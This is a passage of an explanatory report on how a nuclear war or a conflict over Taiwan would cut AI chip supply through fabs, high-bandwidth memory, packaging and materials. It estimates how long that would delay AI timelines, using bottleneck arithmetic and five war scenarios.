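# How a nuclear war would affect chip supply and the timing of advanced AI

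## Background: chips, computing power and AI timelines

A nuclear war could delay advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by destroying the factories that make AI chips, or the data centres and power grids needed to run them. One company, with most of its plants in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most capable chips, and much of the memory inside them comes from South Korea. A war could therefore stop most of the chip supply to AI developers in North America and Europe even if it never reached either continent.

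### Why frontier AI needs so many chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and using it requires an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor handles varied tasks a few at a time, while an AI chip performs thousands of similar multiplications in parallel. The computing power used to train, run and experiment on models is called compute. Developers could in principle use ordinary processors, but Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on Taiwan's chip industry, write that this would cost orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

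Even specialised chips have to work in very large groups. The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip now used as a common unit of measurement, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to do this training run, and 100,000 would need about five months. OpenAI used an estimated 10,000 chips for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly 25,000 newer ones for GPT-4 in 2023, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). OpenAI has since planned a site with 400,000 chips of a still later generation.

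Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies with available breakdowns, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The heads of most of the large developers say they want more chips than they can buy, so there is little spare supply to make up for a loss.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia's engineers begin an H100 by deciding what the chip must do. They then use design software to turn those requirements into a blueprint of the circuit, which they simulate and correct. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the blueprint to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which runs fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon discs called wafers. Designers tailor each blueprint to one production process, using specifications that the fab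 supplies, as IAPS explains. So a company that lost access to its fab would have to find another manufacturer with spare capacity and rework its blueprint for that manufacturer's process.

Fabrication starts from photomasks, plates that carry the circuit's pattern like a stencil. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern onto it, wash part of the film away and etch the material underneath. They then add new material and repeat the process, building up layers over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Each weighs about 165 tons. A leading-edge logic chip is a processor made with the most advanced process in volume use.

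Contamination or a small equipment fault can ruin a chip, so chipmakers track yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If 60 large chips fit on a wafer and 45 work, the yield is 75%. A new or repaired fab that got only 15 working chips per wafer would produce a third as many chips from the same number of wafers. This is one reason a rebuilt fab would not restore supply as soon as it opened.

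A processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, is fast enough and is the most expensive component of the finished product. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the H100's processor and six memory stacks on a slice of silicon that carries signals between them. After tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, the chip is mounted on a board and installed in a server, which goes into a rack.

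Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, and this would also be true during a recovery. The bottleneck stage is the step whose surviving capacity limits the whole chain. For example, if the world had enough processor capacity for 600,000 AI chips a year, enough memory for 200,000 and enough packaging for 500,000, it could make only 200,000 chips a year.

Each chip in the data centre draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven running day and night. According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it.

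Most AI chips are used far from where they are made. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to estimates based on customs data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A war confined to East Asia could therefore cut off the supply of new chips while most existing ones kept running, but a war that reached American cities and power plants would threaten both the supply and the existing chips.

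### Measuring what a war would take away

Training a model means adjusting its parameters repeatedly until it performs well. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a request. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every word fragment of training text, while running takes two per parameter for every fragment processed. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore takes 6 × 10^24 operations to train. A 1,000-fragment answer takes 2 × 10^14, so training takes as many operations as 30 billion such answers. A developer with only 3,000 H100s left could keep running existing models, but would need about 13 years to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size.

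Developers also use chips for experiments, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has a research category separate from training and inference.

The stock of compute is the chips already installed, and the flow is the new chips added each year. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many H100 chips. That figure was soon out of date, because Epoch AI found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, one company, Broadcom, which helps produce Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents.

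If chip shipments grow 2.5-fold each year, the latest year accounts for 60% (1 − 1/2.5) of all chips ever shipped, and the latest two years for 84%. Epoch AI notes in *AI chip sales* that two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever. Out of a stock of 15 million, 9 million would have arrived in the past year. Another year of the same growth would add 22.5 million, bringing the total to 37.5 million. If a war stopped production for that year and every installed chip survived, the stock would stay at 15 million, or 40% of what it would otherwise have been. After two years without production, it would be 16% of what it would have been with continued growth.

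AI also improves without new hardware as researchers develop algorithms that reach the same result with less compute, which Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, so a result that takes 6 × 10^25 operations this year would take 10^25 next year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these gains. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If no chips are added but algorithms improve at the same pace, it still grows sixfold.

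Whether that pace could hold is one of the main disputes in the estimate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, which makes a chip shortage look less damaging. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require compute, and Kaplan also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence for a peacetime slowdown in compute growth. Its assumptions exclude a runaway in which AI keeps improving its own software without more hardware. Such a runaway would make the delay from lost chips shorter than the model predicts.

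An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Forecasters often express the milestone as an amount of effective compute, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) do in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The no-war baseline is the expected course of AI development without the war. If a forecaster expects a milestone in 2030 on the baseline and in 2036 after a war, the delay is six years.

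Baseline forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can shift by more than a year within a few months. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it likely to arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An estimate of how many years a war would delay AI therefore has to specify the date of the war and the milestone, since a war in 2030 cannot delay a milestone reached in 2027.

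### Likelihood, delay and value

People who discuss nuclear war and AI often fail to separate how likely a war is, how long it would delay AI, and whether that delay would be good. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a war that would delay AI by ten years. The expected delay is then 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. Someone drawing up an AI timeline today can reasonably use the ten-week figure, and may conclude that nuclear war hardly matters to AI, but anyone asking what the world would look like after a war needs the ten-year figure.

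Separate studies examine the likelihood of war. For example, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near* reviews forecasts and scenarios for a conflict there, which need not become nuclear. The likelihood of war also depends partly on AI. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, argued that automated research would speed up military technology and could undo some of the conditions that now keep the peace. If that is right, the risk of war rises as AI milestones get closer, and a forecaster cannot simply multiply a constant yearly risk by a fixed delay.

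Most of the estimate concerns how long a nuclear war would delay advanced AI, assuming the war happens. That depends on how the war affects factories, chips and people.

Whether the delay would be good depends on what happens during it. Researchers could use ten years to learn how to control AI systems, but hostile governments could also use them to rearm. Even a beneficial delay would not show that the war had done more good than harm, because the harm to its victims must also be counted.

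### How the question arose

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the early 2010s the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that chip factories are a weak point of technological progress, an early version of the idea behind this report. Later writers focused on Taiwan. Yadav and Reason wrote that the consequences of a Chinese invasion were neglected despite their importance for AI research. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objected that forecasters mostly assume any war with China would be about AI, when one could easily start earlier for other reasons. It also described previous discussions as out of date and called for proper modelling of how a conflict would change the forecasts.

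In April 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz closed by the war in Iran, Epoch AI examined how a long closure would affect AI. It looked mainly at compute because it judged the conflict much less likely to disrupt labour and data. That simplification is sensible for a shipping crisis but much weaker for a nuclear war, which could kill engineers as well as stop deliveries.

Few studies treat nuclear war and AI timing together, so a forecaster has to combine work done for other purposes. Climate scientists estimate deaths and hunger. Rutgers' *Nuclear War Between India and Pakistan Could Kill Millions Worldwide*, for example, describes a scenario with more than 100 million immediate deaths, followed by global mass starvation. Economists and security analysts study concentrated supply chains, as in *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* from Italy's Istituto Affari Internazionali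 (IAI). AI forecasters model compute, usually assuming peace. The estimate is weakest on questions that span these fields, because neither famine models nor compute models estimate how lost harvests would delay the reopening of fabs.

The estimate has eight steps:

1. Find the stages of chip production that have no substitute.
2. Choose a war scenario and estimate what it would destroy.
3. Estimate how long chip production would take to recover.
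4. Estimate what developers could do with the chips they have left.
5. Compare effective compute with the no-war baseline and convert the gap into years.
6. Work out who would build advanced AI after the war.
7. Judge whether the delay would make that AI safer.
8. Weigh the effect on AI against the harm of the war itself.

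## Finding the stages of chip production that have no substitute

A stage of chip production has no substitute if losing its plants would stop AI chip production and no other plants could take over within about a year. Most of the world's chip factories (fabs) could not do this. The OECD's *The chip landscape* classified 810 fabs operating in September 2025. Only 48 could make logic chips (processors) on processes below 20 nanometres, and 79 could make the common types of memory. At least 88% of the fabs in each group made nothing else, so a surviving memory fab could not replace a lost processor fab.

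### Leading-edge logic

Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres (nm), although it no longer matches the size of the parts on the chip. A smaller number means a newer process. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel sell 2nm-class chips, the newest in volume production. TSMC makes its 2nm chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's (张) Chinese-language transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call. AI chips tend to use slightly older processes. Nvidia's GB300, for example, is a 4nm chip.

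Taiwan's current share of leading-edge chip capacity is probably about 60%. The 92% often quoted in articles about Taiwan dates from 2019. In 2022 Taiwan made 69% of logic chips below the 10nm class and South Korea made the other 31%, according to a Taiwanese research institute cited in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*. The research firm TrendForce expects Taiwan to have about 55% in 2030 and the United States 28%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts* (2025). A straight line between the 2022 and 2030 figures gives 62% for 2026, but this is a rough estimate because the two organisations may define advanced chips differently.

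Taiwan's share is different under other definitions. The OECD study lists 1.55 million wafers a month of logic below 20nm for Taiwan, 0.84 million for the United States and 0.39 million for China. Taiwan therefore has 56% of the three countries' total and a smaller share of the world's, but this category includes processes more than ten years old. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market, the business of making chips for other companies, at over 78%. That market includes cheap chips for cars and appliances and excludes most of what Intel makes for itself.

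None of these shares measures how much AI depends on Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) reports that TSMC's plants in Taiwan handle nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging. Losing Taiwan would remove around 60% of the world's leading-edge capacity but nearly all of the current supply of AI processors. Intel and Samsung own most of the remaining capacity and use much of it for laptop, server and phone chips. A forecaster should use the higher figure for the first year after a war and the 60% figure for later years, when AI companies would have had time to move their designs.

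How well such a move would work is uncertain. Intel and Samsung both had 2nm-class products on sale in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's customers did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), so their technology is close to TSMC's. But those products were a laptop processor (Intel's Panther Lake) and a phone processor (Samsung's Exynos 2600). AI processors are much larger, and a large chip is more likely to contain a defect, so a process with a good yield on phone chips may have a poor yield on AI chips. Fabs also rarely publish their capacity for each process, which the OECD says severely restricts any assessment of whether one fab could replace another.

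### High-bandwidth memory

South Korea has the same position in memory as Taiwan in processors. SK Hynix accounted for more than half of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sales in 2025, and Samsung and the American firm Micron accounted for nearly all the rest. The two Korean companies make their HBM mainly at home. Micron makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan, so a war that reached both Taiwan and South Korea would damage all three suppliers.

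South Korea can make 4.58 million wafers of common memory a month, compared with 2.37 million in China and 2.21 million in Japan, according to the OECD study. Not all of the Chinese and Japanese capacity could replace Korean HBM, because these totals include flash memory, which stores files and is too slow to serve as a processor's working memory. Japan's largest memory maker, Kioxia, produces only flash.

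New memory fabs are also very large. Some that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron plan would each process the equivalent of 330,000 to 450,000 wafers a month in the OECD's units, or 7% to 10% of South Korea's present capacity. Losing one would noticeably reduce world supply. Planned fabs would add 1.71 million wafers a month in the United States and 2.36 million in South Korea. Micron's fabs account for much of the American addition and, once complete, would be the nearest substitute for Korean memory.

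### Advanced packaging

Nvidia's main chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC has raised its monthly CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers, according to the market research firm IDC (2026), and nearly all of that capacity is in Taiwan. Even in peacetime, packaging shortages have at times limited how many AI chips Nvidia could ship, although there were enough wafers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*).

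On the October call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he believed no other company was mass-producing packages as large as TSMC's largest, which cover about five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Wei has an interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with Nvidia's dependence on TSMC.

The nearest substitutes are Intel, which has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, and Amkor, an American firm with large plants in South Korea. ASE, the biggest independent packaging company, would not help because most of its advanced lines are also in Taiwan. Packaging does not need EUV machines, so lost lines should be easier to replace than a leading-edge fab. But if Taiwan were lost, packaging would probably limit the supply of AI chips more than any other stage until someone replaced those lines.

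### Machines, materials and software

All these plants depend on suppliers in other countries. The table lists the main inputs and how soon losing each would reduce chip output. The times are rough judgements.

| Input | Main suppliers | Nearest substitute | When a loss would reduce output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older lithography machines, with more steps and lower yields | When fabs expand, or when spare parts run out |
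| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | None | When ASML runs out of mirrors |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive film | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | Smaller suppliers elsewhere, after testing | Within months |
| Insulating film inside chip packages | Ajinomoto (Japan) | A few small producers | Within months |
| Machines that etch, coat and inspect wafers | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Rival suppliers, for some steps | When fabs expand, or when spare parts run out |
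| Chip design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Copies already installed | When designers need new features or support |

Processes of 5nm and below depend on ASML's EUV machines, so people often call the company the industry's most important chokepoint. But losing ASML would have little effect at first, because fabs that already had its machines could keep printing chips until they ran out of parts. The damage would come later, when chipmakers tried to replace lost fabs and could not equip them. This would worsen an existing shortage, since TSMC's finance chief described equipment supply as tight on the October call.

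Fabs use up materials every day. Photoresist usually expires within a year, so nobody can stockpile a decade's supply of it. If a war spared Taiwan and South Korea but stopped Japan's chemical plants, chip output could fall within months even if every fab was intact.

### How far production has moved

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the most advanced attempt to make AI chips outside East Asia. Its first fab has produced 4nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the site already contributes to the company's profits.

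The other Arizona fabs are at earlier stages. Builders finished the structure of the second fab in 2025, but TSMC does not expect volume production of 3nm chips there until the third quarter of 2027. Before then, engineers must install the machines and raise the yield, and customers must test their designs on the new line. A count of completed buildings therefore overstates how many chips a country can make. The third fab should produce 2nm chips by the end of the decade. TSMC began work on a fifth on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date. The $265 billion plan calls for between six and more than ten fabs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026).

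TSMC plans to make 3nm chips at its second Japanese fab in 2028. Rapidus, which the Japanese government helped set up, aims to begin volume production of 2nm chips on the northern island of Hokkaido in 2027, but it has never made chips at scale. Intel makes its newest processors in Arizona, and Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, for its leading-edge American fab.

Even so, TSMC is adding more plants in Taiwan than abroad. On the October call, Wei said the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six overseas. SemiMedia cites forecasts that foundry capacity will grow 2.8% a year in Taiwan and 8.4% in the United States between 2025 and 2029, or about 12% and 38% in total, but the United States is starting from a much smaller base. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, also expects most advanced chips to come from Taiwan for the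 foreseeable future.

Chips from Arizona still depend on Taiwan. In July 2026 TSMC made some of the first GB300 processors there, but it had to send them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). Foxconn and Wistron, two Taiwanese electronics makers, have set up server assembly in Texas, so the main gap in the American supply chain is packaging. If Taiwan's packaging plants had stopped in late 2026, the Arizona fab could have kept making AI processors, but almost nobody could have packaged them into working chips.

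Several companies are expanding chip packaging in the United States. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reported that TSMC started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in June to expand American packaging. In July, Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance for American capacity. Amkor is building a campus in Arizona at a planned cost of $12 billion. Customers' commitments already exceed the capacity of the first phase, and Amkor expects to complete the second phase, which is nearly twice as large, by the end of 2029. A war in 2030 might therefore leave the United States with a working supply chain for some AI chips, while a war in 2027 would not.

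The dependence on people will probably last longer. TSMC brought in engineers from Taiwan to start its first Arizona fab, and it develops its new processes in Taiwan. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, 26 of TSMC's 30 core executives are Taiwanese. If Taiwan were lost, the Arizona staff could presumably keep running a process they already knew. Introducing a new process would be much harder, although TSMC's plans for Arizona include a research centre.

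### The bottleneck rule

A forecaster can turn the idea of a bottleneck stage into a formula. If each stage's surviving capacity is a share of what AI chips used before the war, then:

output = the smallest of (logic, memory, packaging)

If a war left logic capacity at 30% of its pre-war level, memory at 80% and packaging at 10%, chip output would be at most 10% of its pre-war level. Averaging the three would give 40%, four times that limit. Multiplying them would give 2.4%, which is too low because the same 10% of chips can use the surviving capacity at every stage.

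The rule also shows where repairs would help. In this example, each percentage point of packaging that engineers restored would add a point of output until packaging reached 30%, when logic would become the bottleneck. Before that point, a new processor fab would not increase the number of AI chips. Likewise, if packaging could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%, a better estimate of memory would not improve the forecast.

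Actual output could be higher than the rule suggests, because companies could move capacity from other products to AI, use up stocks, and redesign their chips to need less of whatever was scarce.

Switching capacity from phone chips, the obvious source of extra capacity, to AI chips would not raise output in the example, because packaging would still be at 10%. It would only raise the supply of logic. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones made up 21%. If revenue roughly tracks capacity, giving AI and other high-performance chips all the surviving phone capacity would raise their supply by about 31% (21/68), taking logic in the example from 30% to 39%. TSMC already shifts production between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm processes, and has converted some 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips.

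Stocks help only if they are in the right place and at the right stage of production. TSMC held 82 days of inventory in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about 22% of a year's production. Much of this consists of unfinished wafers and materials inside its own plants, and a war that destroyed the plants would probably destroy them too. Stocks of memory would not help either while packaging was the bottleneck. Finished AI chips would help. If companies outside the war zone held finished chips equal to 4% of a year's output, deliveries in the first year could rise from 10% to 14% of that output, but they would fall back to 10% in the second year.

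Redesigning chips to avoid advanced packaging takes longer but could have a lasting effect. Some chips that can run AI models, including those in gaming computers, use ordinary memory on a circuit board and need no advanced packaging, though they run large models more slowly. In the example, packaging at 10% leaves logic capacity of 20% unused. If engineers used that capacity to make simpler chips, each doing a quarter of the work of a normal AI chip, they would add 5 percentage points (20% × 0.25), for a total of 15%. The figure of a quarter is only illustrative. It would be too high for training the largest models, which depends on moving data quickly between chips, and perhaps too low for running small ones.

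A forecaster could therefore start with the estimate from the bottleneck rule and then raise it. In the first year, most of the increase would come from stocks of finished chips, since a redesigned chip would rarely be ready in time.

### The 2026 Iran war as a test

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 tested how the chip industry copes with losing an important input. Shipping through the strait mostly stopped after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, cutting off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and around a third of its helium. Taiwan and South Korea generate 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas, which they import by sea. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and to keep unwanted gases away from them. A physicist told Marketplace that neon could replace helium in some of these uses but might cost 10,000 times as much (*Can chip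 manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

In April, Epoch AI judged that the closure would probably not interrupt AI chip production, even if it lasted many more months. On energy, it argued that electricity costs little compared with what chips earn. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. This cost about $3 billion, under 3% of TSMC's revenue. In one of Epoch AI's examples, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If $300 of that $10,000 went on electricity, a tenfold rise in power prices would add $2,700, and Nvidia would still keep most of its $30,000 gross profit. By comparison, gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%.

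Epoch AI made a similar argument about helium, though it said it was less sure of this one. It cited an estimate that chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium. With a third of the supply gone, the remaining 67% was nearly three times what they needed. Chipmakers could outbid many other users, such as makers of party balloons, although finding and transporting the gas might be difficult. The news site Transformer was more worried in *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*. It reported that South Korea had enough helium to last until June, that things could get worse after that, and that the Gulf also supplies much of the bromine chipmakers use.

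Taiwan was badly exposed to a loss of supply from Qatar, which provided nearly 88% of its rare gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July 2026, however, customs data showed that the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

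The shortage continued, but Epoch AI's forecast held up for at least seven months. Marketplace reported in November that about 30% of the world's helium was still cut off and that one supplier had restricted its deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said she had not heard of any company shutting its plants. Her remark is weak evidence by itself, but TSMC's results are much stronger. Its revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, 16% higher than in the second, and its inventory fell from 87 days' worth to 82 because it shipped more wafers. Its profit margin fell slightly, which the company blamed mainly on the cost of starting 2nm production. By October it expected its revenue for 2026 to grow by about 44%.

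The war did more direct harm to data centres in the Gulf. Iranian strikes hit Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates and interrupted their services, although these were not AI data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI with a planned capacity of more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres, so losing all of them would have left most AI computing power intact. It was more concerned about losing investment from Gulf funds, which put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI. But total AI spending may soon exceed $1 trillion a year, so the Gulf's share would be a few per cent.

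The loss of Qatari helium raised prices, but chipmakers coped because most of the world's supply remained and they could outbid the many other industries that used it. Paying more would not make up for the loss of TSMC's packaging plants in a nuclear war in East Asia, because there would be no large group of other users to outbid. Nvidia could offer ten times the usual price and still get few more chips, since the plants to make them would not exist. High profits would help pay for new plants, but those would take years to build.

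Paying more for scarce shared materials works only if sellers are allowed to sell and ships can sail. On July 10, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own supply (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). In October, the American government classed helium as a critical material (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). After a nuclear war, governments would probably hold back far more than helium. If no tanker could reach Taiwan, its fabs would have to close once their fuel ran out, whatever they were willing to pay.

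Asian chipmakers got through 2026 partly by buying helium from the United States, whose supply the war had not cut off. Wang (2026) warns in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that this has made them dependent on American supply. A nuclear war confined to East Asia would not cut off American helium, but it might leave few fabs to use it. If a war struck the United States but spared Taiwan and South Korea, fabs there could lose their main source of helium while Qatari supplies were still cut off.

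## Choosing a war scenario and estimating what it would destroy

The number of warheads used in a nuclear war is a poor predictor of how much AI chip production would be lost. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions of people without stopping any bottleneck stage of chip production, whereas a non-nuclear blockade of Taiwan could stop nearly all AI chip production. A forecaster therefore has to choose a specific war before estimating how long it would delay advanced AI.

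Little research covers the wars that matter most for chips. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, found that most economic studies assume very large attacks. Few model limited nuclear use in one region, or the effects on countries that escape attack but depend on trade. A regional war that closed Taiwan's fabs but left American data centres running would involve both.

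### Five wars

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study the US Congress ordered, gives warhead numbers for several possible wars. Most of these numbers are based on the assumption that each side would use about half its available weapons. The study gives no probabilities for these wars and warns that the true numbers could be more than twice as high or less than half as high.

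The non-nuclear comparison is a blockade or conventional war over Taiwan. If Taiwan's plants had already stopped when the first nuclear weapon exploded, the explosion would add little to the first year's loss of chips, and blaming the whole loss on nuclear weapons would overstate their effect. The explosion could still make rebuilding much harder. If a blockade stopped the plants for three months, the world would lose at least a quarter of a year's output from them, and a long occupation could raise that to a full year's.

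Limited nuclear use in East Asia is the hardest case to estimate because the location matters more than the number of weapons. In the smallest National Academies scenario, a country uses one weapon away from any city to show its resolve. A similar explosion at sea might damage no chip plants but could still keep ships away from Taiwan, since most insurers exclude nuclear war from their standard policies, as Stoutland and colleagues point out. But an explosion near certain industrial districts could remove much of the world's capacity for advanced packaging or HBM production.

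For India and Pakistan, the study assumes 150 warheads, all in its smallest size class. Neither country hosts a bottleneck stage of the chip supply chain. India's main contribution to AI chips is design work. About a fifth of the world's chip designers live there, by a commonly quoted estimate. Losing many of them would delay future chips more than it would reduce the supply of existing ones.

A general war between the United States and Russia would involve about 2,000 warheads, 400 of them in or next to cities. It would probably wreck the American part of the chip industry, including the new fabs in Arizona, the design firms and several makers of chip machinery. If the fighting spread across Europe, it could also reach ASML and Zeiss. Taiwan might escape attack, and so might South Korea, although it hosts American troops.

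For a general war between the United States and China, the study assumes 400 warheads, with 180 in or next to cities. That is a fifth of the US–Russia total, but the war would probably be worse for chip supply, because it could easily begin over Taiwan and spread to the American plants that would otherwise replace Taiwan's. A later war could also be larger, since the study estimates China's stockpile at about 500 weapons and says it could reach 1,000 by 2030.

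| War | Stages it would probably stop | Stages it would probably leave |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade or conventional war over Taiwan | Most AI logic and advanced packaging; Micron's plants in Taiwan | South Korean memory; Japanese materials; American and European machines; the Arizona fab |
| Limited nuclear use in East Asia | Possibly none; possibly Taiwanese logic and packaging, or South Korean memory | American and European machines and software; the Arizona fab |
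| India–Pakistan war | None, apart from some design work | Logic, memory, packaging, machines and materials |
| General US–Russia war | American fabs, machine makers and design firms; ASML and Zeiss if the war spread across Europe | Taiwanese logic and packaging and South Korean memory, until supplies ran short |
| General US–China war | Taiwanese logic and packaging; American fabs, machine makers and design firms; Chinese fabs | ASML and Zeiss; perhaps South Korean memory and Japanese materials |

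### Losing fabs without direct hits

A fab can stop even if no weapon lands near it. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories inoperable because they rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and help diagnosing faults. Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but his list matches the foreign suppliers that leading-edge fabs are known to use.

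Electricity would probably fail first. Many chipmaking steps take place in vacuum chambers or furnaces, and a sudden power cut ruins wafers that are partway through. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company needed more than a month to return to normal production, in peacetime, with its staff and suppliers available.

Taiwan's government could ration power in favour of chips. TSMC uses only about 8% of the island's electricity, so its fabs might keep running after most of the supply had gone. But Taiwan imports coal and oil as well as gas, and a damaged grid might not deliver what power remained. A fab with its own generators could still close because a chemical supplier had none. *Estimating the cascading global impacts of gas disruptions in Qatar* (2026) uses a model of trade between industries to trace how a loss of Qatari gas would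 reach Taiwan's electronics industry indirectly, through chains of up to three links.

Machines and people are the other weak points. According to Yadav and Reason, advanced lithography machines need so much maintenance and oversight that they might not work properly for even a day unattended. Engineers could die, flee, join the army or refuse to work for an occupier. Radioactive fallout could also keep them away from an undamaged plant, but the National Academies study does not cover fallout.

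These problems would limit what China could gain by capturing the fabs. Yadav and Reason pointed out that China could not take over production without willing engineers, including ASML's, and an uninterrupted supply of foreign inputs. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, made the same point as Liu when he said that China would get no golden eggs even if it had the "golden hen". Yadav and Reason also thought that a Taiwanese threat to demolish the fabs would not be credible, that sabotage was a more believable last resort, and that a mass evacuation of key staff was unlikely.

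"Inoperable" is probably too strong a word for Taiwan's older lines. Chinese engineers run many older fabs at home, and they might restart these lines if the machines survived. But they have no experience running EUV machines in volume production, because export controls have kept ASML from selling them to China. For the first year after a seizure, a forecaster can reasonably assume that Taiwan would supply almost no AI processors to anyone, including China.

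### Estimating the damage to industry

Direct hits need a different method. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, estimated industrial damage in three steps:

1. They worked out how far from an explosion a weapon of a given power would destroy buildings, using historical data and a model of fires. The destroyed area grows more slowly than the power of the weapon. Under the standard rule for blast alone, the radius grows with the cube root of the power, so a weapon ten times as powerful destroys about 4.6 times the area.
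2. They combined these radii with the locations of industrial sites in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, to find how much industry each attack would destroy directly.
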